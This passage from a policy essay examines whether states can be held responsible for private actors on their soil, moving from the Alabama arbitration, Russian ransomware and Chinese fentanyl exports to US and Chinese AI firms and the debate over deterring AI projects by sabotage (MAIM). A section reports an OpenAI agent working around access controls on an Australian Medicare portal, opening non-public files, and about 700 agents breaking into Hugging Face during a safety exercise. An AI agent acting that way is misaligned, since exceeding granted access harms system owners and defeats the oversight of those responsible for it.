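Holding the rams was still awkward for Britain because the government had detained them before it could prove anything. One lawyer in Parliament summed up its defense as "We have violated the law for the purpose of vindicating the law." The government formally seized the ships on 27 October, as a later debate in Hansard records. Meanwhile, it sent its naval attaché in Paris to inspect Bravay's papers. Although he found them convincing, the government kept the ships and opened talks in November to buy them. Britain bought both, and a newspaper report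 reproduced in pdavis.nl's *The Channel Squadron visit to Cherbourg in 1865* lists one of them, the *Wyvern*, with the British fleet. The purchase kept the rams from the Confederacy without a trial that the government might have lost.

The case also bears on premise 3. The United States could have attacked British shipping and invaded Canada. Britain could have done enormous harm in reply by breaking the blockade and perhaps saving the Confederacy. Seward and Adams therefore chose their words carefully, but they still spoke up, because they might also have lost the war if the blockade failed. In the terms used earlier, B was large enough to justify some risk of a very large L.

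### The Geneva award and due diligence

Detaining the rams did not compensate the owners of the ships that the *Alabama* had burned, and the United States pressed their claims for years after the war. In the Treaty of Washington of May 1871, Britain expressed regret that the cruisers had escaped, and the two governments agreed to submit the claims to five arbitrators. Britain, the United States, Italy, Switzerland and Brazil each named one.

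The treaty set out three rules for neutral governments. A neutral government had to use "due diligence" to stop anyone from fitting out a warship in its territory for use against a country it was at peace with. It could not let either side in a war use its ports as a naval base or to get arms and recruits. And it had to use due diligence to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from breaching these duties. Britain denied that this had been the law during the war but agreed to let the arbitrators judge it by these rules, as *The Treaty of Washington* explains. Britain and the United States promised to follow the rules in future.

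Due diligence means taking as much care as the danger calls for. A government that takes that care is not liable if a ship slips away, but a careless one is liable even if it wanted the ship stopped. The London Gazette, the British government's official journal, printed a legal argument stressing that none of the rules required a neutral to prevent such acts in all circumstances.

The tribunal set a demanding standard of care. Its award, reproduced in full on Trans-Lex, a database of international commercial law, required neutrals to act "in exact proportion to the risks" their failure would create for a country at war. A warship that could cripple a country's trade therefore required more effort than a smuggled crate of rifles. The arbitrators also held that Britain could not plead that its own statute had left it without the power to act, since it could have changed the statute. The United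 States had changed its own law after the Canadian rebellion of 1837, when Congress gave officials temporary power to seize suspicious ships before guilt was settled.

The findings on particular ships show how the standard worked:

| Ship | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Alabama* | Britain liable, unanimously | It ignored repeated warnings, ordered the ship's detention too late, and later welcomed it into colonial ports |
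| *Florida* | Britain liable, 4 to 1 | It failed to act on the facts in Liverpool and was negligent in the Bahamas |
| *Shenandoah* | Not liable for its departure from London, but liable after its stay in Melbourne, 3 to 2 | It sailed as a merchant ship and became a warship near Madeira, but secretly recruited men in Melbourne |
| *Georgia*, *Sumter* and three others | Not liable, unanimously | The arbitrators found no failure of duty |

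On 14 September 1872 the arbitrators awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold, by four votes to one. They refused to add the cost of chasing the cruisers or the profits that shipowners might have made. The British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, would not sign the award, although he agreed that Britain had lacked due diligence over the *Alabama*. Britain paid anyway, and according to Project Runeberg the United States received the money, £3,196,874, on 9 September 1873.

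The tribunal required less proof against a host than most later rules on armed groups do. A host could be liable for carelessness alone, and the tribunal did not examine whether Britain had controlled the Confederate agents. The Nicaragua test would have required proof of that control. Corr's "negligence doctrine" for stolen nuclear material uses similar reasoning, but Corr proposed retaliation rather than the kind of payment the United States accepted.

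Britain had its own reasons to accept the rules. Historion notes that Liverpool merchants began to worry during the war when they saw how easily one cruiser destroyed an enemy's trade. Britain had more merchant ships than any other country, and in its next war an enemy might order cruisers from American yards. In 1870, before the treaty, Parliament passed a stricter Foreign Enlistment Act that let the government detain a ship on reasonable suspicion. The change in British conduct lasted, probably because Britain expected to need the same protection.

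### Russia and the ransomware gangs

In May 2021 criminals attacked the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attack caused fuel shortages on the East Coast. In July, REvil, a gang believed to be based in Russia, attacked companies in several countries through software made by the American firm Kaseya.

President Joe Biden telephoned President Vladimir Putin on 9 July. He told reporters afterwards that when an attack came from Russian soil, "even though it's not sponsored by the state", he expected Russia to act if the United States gave it enough information about who was responsible. Asked whether there would be consequences if it did not, he said "Yes" (PBS, *Biden tells Putin Russia must crack down on cybercriminals*). The White House did not think the Kremlin was behind the attacks, according to The Moscow Times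 (2021), but American officials held it responsible for at least failing to restrain the gangs. Biden was therefore complaining that Russia tolerated the gangs, and the broader readings of the harboring doctrine also covered toleration.

His demand had some basis in commitments Russia had already accepted. Since 2004, governments at the United Nations have negotiated standards for conduct in cyberspace. One, as described in the Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025), is that states should prevent the use of their territory for malicious operations against other states. This standard resembles due diligence, but no court or tribunal can enforce it against an unwilling state.

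Biden also offered Russia a way to cooperate. In June the two presidents had set up a group of White House and Kremlin experts, which the Americans used to pass on information about suspects. It did not work smoothly at first, and in July the Kremlin claimed it had received no official requests from American law enforcement, according to CyberScoop.

On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had arrested members of REvil. According to MSSP Alert's *REvil Ransomware Arrests Russia Apprehends Alleged Colonial Pipeline Hacker*, the Russians reported searching 25 addresses linked to 14 people and seizing more than 426 million rubles, $600,000, 500,000 euros and 20 expensive cars. The Russian authorities said they had acted at the request of the United States, DW reported. An American official said that one of those arrested was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline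 attack.

It is hard to tell why Russia acted six months after the call. The information the Americans shared may have helped, since it made the demand specific and left Russia unable to plead ignorance. Russia may also have feared consequences, although Biden never said publicly what they would be. The timing suggests another motive, because Russia was massing troops on Ukraine's border. Nextgov's *Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker* (2022) cites observers who thought that Russia could have made the arrests months earlier and now wanted to distract attention from Ukraine. The American official told reporters that Washington considered the arrests unrelated to Ukraine, but Axios' *U.S. confirms Russia arrested REvil ransomware hackers* (2022) quotes the same official declining to speak for Russia's motives.

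Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, less than six weeks after the arrests. In April a Russian security official said that the United States had closed the communication channel on cybercrime. Russia did not hand over any of the suspects. Its prosecutors had charged them with payment offenses instead of the attacks, and without American evidence they were unlikely to prove more. Russian courts later convicted at least eight of the men and released four of them in 2025 because their time in detention covered their sentences.

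Ransom payments are a rough measure of the overall problem, since they include payments to gangs outside Russia and leave out victims who refused to pay. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in early 2024 that victims paid $983 million in 2021, $567 million in 2022 and $1.1 billion in 2023. The fall in 2022 came mostly after cooperation had ended, so the arrests are unlikely to explain much of it. The war had disrupted some of the gangs, and victims had become warier of paying people who might be under sanctions. Payments in 2023 were higher than in 2021, so one round of arrests did not lead to a lasting reduction.

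### China and the fentanyl trade

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has caused most American overdose deaths in recent years. Mexican criminal groups make much of the supply from precursor chemicals, which they buy largely from private companies in China.

On 1 February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a 10% tariff on Chinese goods because of this trade, and in March doubled it to 20%. In the order he accused the Chinese government of subsidizing companies that exported the chemicals and of giving "safe haven" to Chinese criminal groups that laundered drug money. He also argued that China had enough police and surveillance to stop the trade, so in Arsenault and Bacon's terms he was accusing it of lacking will rather than capability.

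China called fentanyl an American problem and pointed to the controls it already had. It also retaliated with tariffs on American energy, machinery and farm products. American officials must have expected this kind of response from the world's second-largest economy, and they imposed their fentanyl tariff anyway. Fear of retaliation does not seem to rule out an economic threat when the likely response is also economic.

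Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. On 10 November the United States halved the fentanyl tariff to 10%, and China began to require licenses for exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada. The partial cut rewarded China for acting and left Washington something to bargain with. But the meeting also produced a truce over rare earths, soybeans and other tariffs. China had cut off supplies of rare earths, metals that American industry needs, and the cutoff probably did as much as the drug controls to win the tariff reduction.

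In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the fentanyl tariff did not authorize tariffs, which ended the tariff after about a year. Trump replaced it and his other emergency tariffs with a general tariff under a law that deals with the balance of payments rather than drugs, and that allows such tariffs for only 150 days unless Congress extends them. He could target China again under other trade laws, but they require an investigation first. The punishment therefore ended because of a US court ruling, not because China complied or retaliated.

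Overdose deaths cannot show whether the tariff worked. They fell by about 27% in 2024, before it existed, so a further fall could have causes other than Chinese controls. Earlier Chinese controls had mixed results. In May 2019, after American pressure, China banned the unlicensed production of all varieties of fentanyl. Direct shipments to the United States dropped, but Chinese companies sold precursors to Mexican groups instead. As with bin Laden's move from Sudan to Afghanistan, the host did what the United States had asked, but the threat continued through another country.

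### What the three cases have in common

| Host | Private actor | Demand | Pressure | What the host did | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1862–72 | Shipbuilders and Confederate agents | Keep the warships in port, then pay for the damage | Privateering bill, hints of war, later arbitration | Held and bought the rams, paid $15.5 million | Yes |
| Russia, 2021–22 | Ransomware gangs | Act against identified gangs | Unspecified consequences, shared evidence | Arrested members of REvil | Only until the invasion of Ukraine |
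| China, 2025–26 | Chemical exporters and money launderers | Stop the flow of precursors and drug money | Tariffs of 10% and then 20% | Retaliated, then restricted exports of 13 chemicals | Too early to tell |

In each case the host had enough control to comply. Britain could hold two ships in a dock, the FSB could find suspects at their homes, and China could license exports. Pearlman and Atzili would expect such threats to be more likely to work than Israel's threats to Lebanon.

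Hosts complied more fully when the demand was clearer. Everyone could see whether the rams were still in port. Russia could partly satisfy Biden's demand by arresting one gang and leaving others alone. The demand on China had no clear end point, because some chemicals would always get through and Washington could always say that China had not done enough. A host in that position may doubt that complying will end the punishment, in which case q in the earlier formula is high and the host gains little by complying.

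Whether compliance lasts seems to depend most on the host's own interest. Britain wanted the rule for its own shipping and kept to it after the war. Russia had much less to gain, since its gangs usually avoided Russian victims, and its cooperation ended when the wider relationship broke down. China likewise suspended counternarcotics talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed them after Biden met Xi in November 2023. A great power that helps mainly in return for good relations can withdraw that help over a dispute unrelated to the private group.

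These cases cannot show how often such demands succeed. They are prominent because the host acted, and great powers may have ignored many quieter requests. The United States also applied the pressure in every case, so the cases show little about how it would respond as the host.

### Whether these were uses of the harboring doctrine

All three cases share the doctrine's central idea that a host must answer for private actors it fails to stop, but they differ from it mainly in the punishment. Bush warned the Taliban that they would share the terrorists' fate, while the United States demanded that Britain pay for American losses and imposed tariffs on Chinese goods. Neither the ransomware demand nor the fentanyl tariff would count as triadic coercion under Pearlman and Atzili's definition, which requires military threats or strikes.

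The fentanyl tariff is nevertheless the clearest evidence against a broad version of premise 2. The United States publicly accused another great power of sheltering criminals, punished the state itself and offered relief if it acted against them. The ransomware case is weaker evidence, because Biden may have meant to target the gangs' computers rather than Russia.

Of the three cases, only Adams's note might contradict the narrow version of the claim, that no great power has threatened another with war over a private group on its soil. It is a counterexample if the United States was already a great power in 1863 and if a warning that its author later disowned still counts as a threat. Both are arguable. The Union had a growing fleet of ironclads and a large army, though the army was busy fighting in the South. Russell plainly read Adams's letters as hinting at hostilities, since he complained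 about it. But Adams based his case on the duties of a neutral in a war between others, which were much better established in 1863 than any duty to restrain private groups in peacetime.

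## The United States and China as hosts of frontier AI firms

An AI firm can have its legal seat in one state, its data centers in a second and its researchers in a third, so a coercer must first decide which state to threaten. The state where the firm has its legal seat can fine it, and that state's courts can order the directors to stop a project. The state that hosts the data centers can cut off their electricity. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company that also owns the data centers DeepMind uses. A British order could disrupt DeepMind's research, but an American order could also restrict its access to money and chips.

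Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are harder to tie to one country because anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, people in many countries downloaded them. A foreign threat might still have made China stop DeepSeek's next training run, but no state could have recalled the copies.

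For the purposes of a threat, then, a firm's host is any state that can do what the coercer demands. A coercer that wants to stop a training run can threaten the state where the firm is legally based or the state where its data centers are, and American companies' projects in the Gulf give it more states to choose from. No state can withdraw published weights, so a coercer that demands this has no host to threaten.

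### Where the models and the computing power are

The table combines the 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index with the research group Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of where the world's large AI supercomputers are. The Index counts each country's "notable" models, which include influential models as well as the most capable ones.

| Host | Notable models released in 2024 | Share of known AI supercomputing power, March 2025 |
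|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | About 75% |
| China | 15 | About 15% |
| France | 3 | Within the 10% below |
| Canada, Israel, Saudi Arabia, South Korea | 1 each | Within the 10% below |
| All hosts except the United States and China | 7 | About 10% |

The United States and China account for 55 of the 62 models and about 90% of the computing power, which supports premise 4. Both measures are crude, because a model can be notable without being at the frontier, and Epoch AI's data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power. The data may be less complete for China, where companies have reasons to hide which chips they own.

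The figures are also more than a year old, but the United States and China are still the two leaders. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States still has an advantage and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. VOA reported his view in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, published after the two countries' September 2026 summit.

### How the two governments support their firms

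The United States does not require a license to train a frontier model, but since October 2022 it has required one to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The federal government is also a large customer of frontier AI firms. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The same month, the White House published an action plan to offer data-center builders faster permits and federal land, and to promote American AI abroad.

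China has licensed public chatbots and similar services since August 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering them, and regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The rules mainly govern the content that Chinese users see and do not limit how capable a model may be. State investors put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into a third national chip fund in 2024, and some cities subsidize computing power for AI companies. In August 2025 the government adopted a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030.

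Firms do not always obey the governments that support them. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Because the dispute was about military use of existing models, it provides little evidence about whether Washington could order a company to stop training new ones. It does show that an American firm can fight its own government in court, a recourse bin Laden almost certainly lacked under the Taliban.

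### Harboring or ordinary rivalry

The United States and China both resemble what Arsenault and Bacon call a sponsored haven, where the government supports the group and is able to remove it. The harboring doctrine can still apply when the host wants the group there, as Pakistan's army wanted the Afghan Taliban. It matters more whether the foreign complaint is really about the private actor.

If the United States nationalized OpenAI, China would have at least as much reason to fear American superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. China's main worry would therefore be American power, with the firm as a means of getting it. That is ordinary rivalry between states, and calling it harboring only adds an accusation.

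The host would not want some other harms, such as a firm's AI agent accidentally breaking into a foreign hospital's computers, or criminals using the firm's model to design a weapon. The host would then be at fault for failing to supervise a private actor, much as Britain was over the *Alabama*. "Harboring" describes this reasonably well, at least once the host knows of the danger. Loss of control over a superintelligent system would also belong in this category, although a race between two rival states could easily cause it.

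### How MAIM is supposed to work

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is a proposal for managing the rivalry, published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning and answers the proposal's critics.

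"Superintelligence Strategy" starts from the fear that a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Russia, the paper argues, would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system only peacefully. The most likely route to superintelligence is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and each generation builds the next. A small lead could then become a very large one, or the state attempting the recursion could lose control of the result. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to sabotage the project before it is complete.

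The proposal organizes the sabotage as an escalation ladder. Espionage comes first, because a state has to know how far its rival has progressed. Covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, comes next, followed by open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centers. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis notes that the ladder ends in broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The early rungs give the rival a chance to back down before the damage becomes severe.

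None of this requires a weak host. The harboring doctrine was meant to make a host act against its guest, so it depended on what the host could do and what it feared. A cyberattack that ruins a training run is brute force, in the terms used earlier, because it requires no action by the host. The threat of such an attack is a deterrent because a government that expects to lose its project may decide not to start it.

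MAIM relies instead on each side being able to disrupt the other's projects. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They want states to stay partly exposed by not hardening their projects in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. Under Premise 3, a host's ability to retaliate is the obstacle to threatening it, whereas under MAIM each side can threaten the other.

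Hendrycks and Khoja's precedent for MAIM is weaker than the theory. They compare MAIM to preemptive American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, but Iran is not a great power and could not do comparable harm to the United States. The example supports only the undisputed claim that a state will sabotage a dangerous project in a weaker country.

### What changes when survival is at stake

In the earlier numerical example, attacking a dangerous host had an expected loss of 520 and a benefit of 100, so the threat to attack was not believable. If a government thinks a rival's superintelligence endangers its survival, the benefit B might rise from 100 to 10,000. The threat to attack would then be believable unless the chance of retaliation exceeded 99.8%.

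That assumes the attack works. If it might fail, the benefit has to be multiplied by the chance of success. With an expected loss of 520, a 6% chance of success would still be enough. But a missile strike on an American data center is far more likely than a quiet cyberattack to bring retaliation. If the chance of retaliation were one half, the expected loss would be 20 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,020, and the attacker would need slightly more than a 50% chance of success. Attacks that are more likely to destroy a project are probably also more likely to start a war.

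The rival can reason the same way. Suppose it thinks that giving up its project would leave it at the coercer's mercy, a loss C of 10,000. If the coercer would punish refusal by destroying the same project, the damage D is also 10,000. The rival gains by complying only if C < (p − q) × D, which is impossible because p − q can't exceed 1. It might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

The result changes if the coercer also stops. The host then gives up a possible lead but no longer risks domination, so C might fall to 2,000. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, complying saves the host 8,000, four times C. But p and q now depend on whether each side can check that the other has stopped. A threat of sabotage may therefore be much more useful for getting a rival to negotiate than for making it stop alone.

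### Could sabotage stop a project?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recounts their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They added that a state that reached superintelligence in time could use it to block the attack.

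Abecassis expects sabotage to cause delay at most. Developers who notice tampering with a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and AI hardware is more varied and has more owners. Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises in which players act as governments. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but he had not yet seen even unrestricted cyberattacks or physical strikes halt development. He concedes that the sample is small.

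Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's projects depend on enormous data centers and a fragile supply chain, and that defending them would take significant time and effort and make a developer less competitive. This answers the claim that states cannot do serious damage, but it answers Abecassis less well, because even the interruption to the chip supply that they describe would last only months or years. Such a delay could still be very valuable if the other side used it to catch up or negotiate, but it would not remove the danger.

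### Could anyone see the line being crossed?

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, can be detected in time to respond, and can usually be traced to one country. By contrast, AI improves in small steps, so a rival that objects to no single step may end up accepting all of them. A company could also do some of the work in hidden or scattered data centers. Wildeford and Delaney add that advanced AI could imitate another country's methods of attack, so the victim might not know whom to punish.

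Abecassis argues that dangerous AI progress is hard to distinguish from ordinary progress, even with good intelligence. A model that is better at programming in general is probably also better at AI research, so a ban on dangerous progress would also cover much ordinary progress. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. He also considers the plan circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but needs the inspections to know when sabotage is justified.

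In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a usable line. They say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Against Wildeford and Delaney, they argue that deterrence does not need exact lines. For example, no rival has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. Continuing talks could make vague lines clearer, and inspections could support earlier ones. On attribution, they say MAIM does not involve punishing anyone, so it can work even if the victim never learns who attacked.

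The power grid is not a close parallel, because everyone would notice a blackout, while a recursion might look from outside like heavy but ordinary use of a data center. The reply about attribution is stronger for deterrence than for bargaining. A government may hesitate to build something that unknown enemies are likely to wreck, but it can't negotiate a halt with an attacker it can't identify. If the victim guesses wrongly, it may retaliate against an innocent country.

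### Would a rival give in, or fight?

Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman and his colleagues as saying that halting a program leaves a state essentially as badly off as losing it to sabotage. This is the case above in which C equals D. Abecassis further concludes that a coercer would have to threaten more than the project, perhaps other industries or military targets. A threat meant to deny the rival success would then become a threat of punishment, with a greater risk of war.

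Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if the rival keeps pursuing superintelligence. The threat would push the rival toward safer methods of development and make it spend on defenses, and a refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also deny that a state would pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences if it expected such resistance. The first part of this reply is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than the word "deterrence" suggests, since a state can slow a rival without deterring it.

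Wildeford and Delaney question whether the rival would be frightened enough to attack. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States, it could probably steal American model weights, and its nuclear forces might survive whatever an early superintelligence could do. Attacking would also be dangerous, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive AI development could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They add that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on them.

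The most serious objection from Rehman and his colleagues at RAND was that MAIM could itself cause a war. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each government would study the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough that nobody could define. They also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this description better fits the bid for dominance, and that sabotage in response would be self-defense. They say the race would create the danger of misjudgment even without their proposal, which at least adds steps, talks and inspections.

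Rivals might attack each other's data centers whether or not anyone had named the practice, but this doesn't show that the proposal reduces the risk. Announcing sabotage as a legitimate policy could make attacks more likely by making officials more willing to order them and more inclined to suspect them.

Much of the disagreement depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could dominate. He therefore proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and disperse, hide and harden their data centers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. If Mazarr is right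 about the pace, B never comes near 10,000 and there is little reason to strike. On Hendrycks and Khoja's view, however, a country would see its rival's hardened AI project as preparation for a bid for power.

### The odds, and who decides in Washington

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the dispute. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China is the one considering sabotage. He splits the argument into three claims, each conditional on the ones before it:

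1. China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. China then attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. These three probabilities are one researcher's judgments. Lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the product to 15%, and raising each by ten would increase it to 39%. The attacks he considers range from cyberattacks through assassinations of researchers to nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the continent. He thinks China is much less likely to choose attacks toward the nuclear end of that range.

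Delaney warns that his model treats each country as a single decision-maker. He considers this fairly accurate for China, but in the United States private companies make many of the important decisions. He expects the US government to take more control if China starts attacking, which would make the simplification more reasonable.

Before that point, China would have to pressure the American government to restrain companies that the government does not own. Pearlman and Atzili studied the same arrangement in far less capable host states. The United States has the courts, regulators and police to close a data center, but it is less certain that its leaders could agree to do so under foreign pressure. Wildeford and Delaney point out that opponents could portray any settlement as giving in to blackmail. Abecassis adds that a government may let its companies continue because it fears that intervening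 would ruin its chance of winning the race. China might then mistake unwillingness to control the companies for inability, or the reverse, as coercers have done with weaker hosts.

### The agent in the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, on questions about Australian health spending. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the agent worked around access controls on a public website that publishes Medicare statistics. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Investigators are also examining whether it reached three other systems, including the Victorian Department of Health's.

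The damage seems to have been small. The portal held spending totals, not patlients' records, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". OpenAI's review also found no sign that its agent had seen patient records, according to Compton's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (2026).

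Albanese was angrier about the delay. OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing its agents' activity. It had begun the review partly because nearly 700 agents built with its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise in July. OpenAI did not tell Australia about the breach of the Medicare portal until 10 September, when it emailed a department's general address. Australian officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them almost two weeks later, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*, which dates the breach to 18 July instead of June.

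The Australian government publicly held OpenAI, rather than the United States, accountable. Albanese expressed his "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The government announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion. Neither Asianet Newsable nor National Herald reports any demand on the American government, though the two allies may have discussed the matter privately.

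Fear of retaliation might explain this, but so could several other facts about the case. The harm was minor, Australia depends on the United States for its security, and OpenAI had reported the breach itself and offered technical help. There is also no sign that American officials knew what the agent was doing in June, so a doctrine aimed at states that "knowingly" harbor would not have covered the case.

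Australia could also put pressure on OpenAI directly, which the United States could not easily do with al-Qaeda. OpenAI has customers, contracts and a reputation in Australia, and its executives presumably want to travel there. A government that can fine a company, prosecute it or exclude it from the market has little need to threaten the state that hosts it. Australia had already used a mild version of this power in February 2025, when it banned DeepSeek from government devices.

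This option is weaker between the United States and China, the two main hosts. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so Beijing has no market access to take away from them. The host state matters most in cases like this, where the victim state has little leverage over the firm. If an agent from either company damaged a Chinese network, China would have to complain to Washington, retaliate in kind or do nothing.

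### American complaints about copied models

The second dispute involves distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies do this legitimately with their own models, but it also lets competitors copy some abilities without paying for the research behind them. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

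Those numbers come from the accuser. The law is also unsettled, because distillation may break a company's terms of service without breaking any statute. It is awkward for American companies to complain, since they trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking permission.

Two months later, in April 2026, the American government took up the complaint. In a memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of copying American models on an "industrial scale". He promised to share information with American companies and look for ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. China rejected the accusation.

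The complaint resembles the ransomware dispute with Russia because private actors in a great power were allegedly harming foreign companies while the host did little to stop them. But Biden told Putin that he expected Russia to act, whereas Kratsios's memorandum was mainly about what the United States would do in response to the copying. The dispute with China was also more a matter of competition between the two countries, since China's government wants its AI companies to catch up. It has no obvious reason to stop a practice that helps them unless the United States offers something in return or threatens something worse.

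Copying also affects the case for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country which can steal its rival's weights may never fall far enough behind to need sabotage. Distillation copies less than stealing the weights does, but it also helps a country keep up. If the United States stopped both, it would protect its companies but give China more reason to fear being left behind.

### The US-China dialogue so far

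After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Each published its own version of the announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but continued to use its own. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting would take place by November.

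The announcement did not settle what counts as an incident, and the specialists who spoke to VOA gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If something like the Medicare breach happened in China, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's version but probably not under Chan's.

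Triolo also said that each government would first need rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. A government cannot warn another about a breach that its own company has not yet reported, and OpenAI took weeks to tell even the victim.

By 10 November 2026 the dialogue had apparently produced no public result beyond the agreement to hold it. In a speech that day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected its results to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the two sides had agreed to establish the alert channel. He expected Trump and Xi to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails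 because he wanted to keep the American lead.

McGuire thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Even so, a working channel would affect how far each host could be held responsible, because a government warned about one of its firms could no longer say that it did not know. The channel would not oblige either government to restrain its companies or pay for the damage they cause, whereas the Treaty of Washington imposed such duties on Britain.

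## Smaller hosts and the powers that protect them

In early 2025, hosts other than the United States and China had about a tenth of the world's known AI computing power. On this argument, the harboring doctrine might still apply to these hosts. They have little in common, and a threat that would sway one could be useless or reckless against another.

France has its own developer of general-purpose models, Mistral. According to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*, the French defense ministry has hired Mistral to develop a French "AI brain" and keep military intelligence on French servers. France is a small host only in its number of models and chips. It has nuclear-armed submarines, so a government that threatened to bomb a French data center would risk the retaliation described in premise 3. If fear of retaliation exempts China from the harboring doctrine,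 it also exempts France.

According to Just Security, most other governments supply land and electricity while foreign firms keep the models and the chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the most prominent example, although it also has models of its own, such as Jais and K2 Think (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). Such a host could close a data center without losing much technology it controls. But the data center may belong to companies from a great power, and that power would have its own reasons to object.

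The last, hypothetical kind of host is a small state that attracts AI developers by promising not to regulate them, as some small states attract companies by not taxing them. If it had a working police force, no serious weapons and no protector, it would be the ideal target for the doctrine. A developer choosing a haven would see this and probably pick a state with a protector.

### What a coercer can withhold

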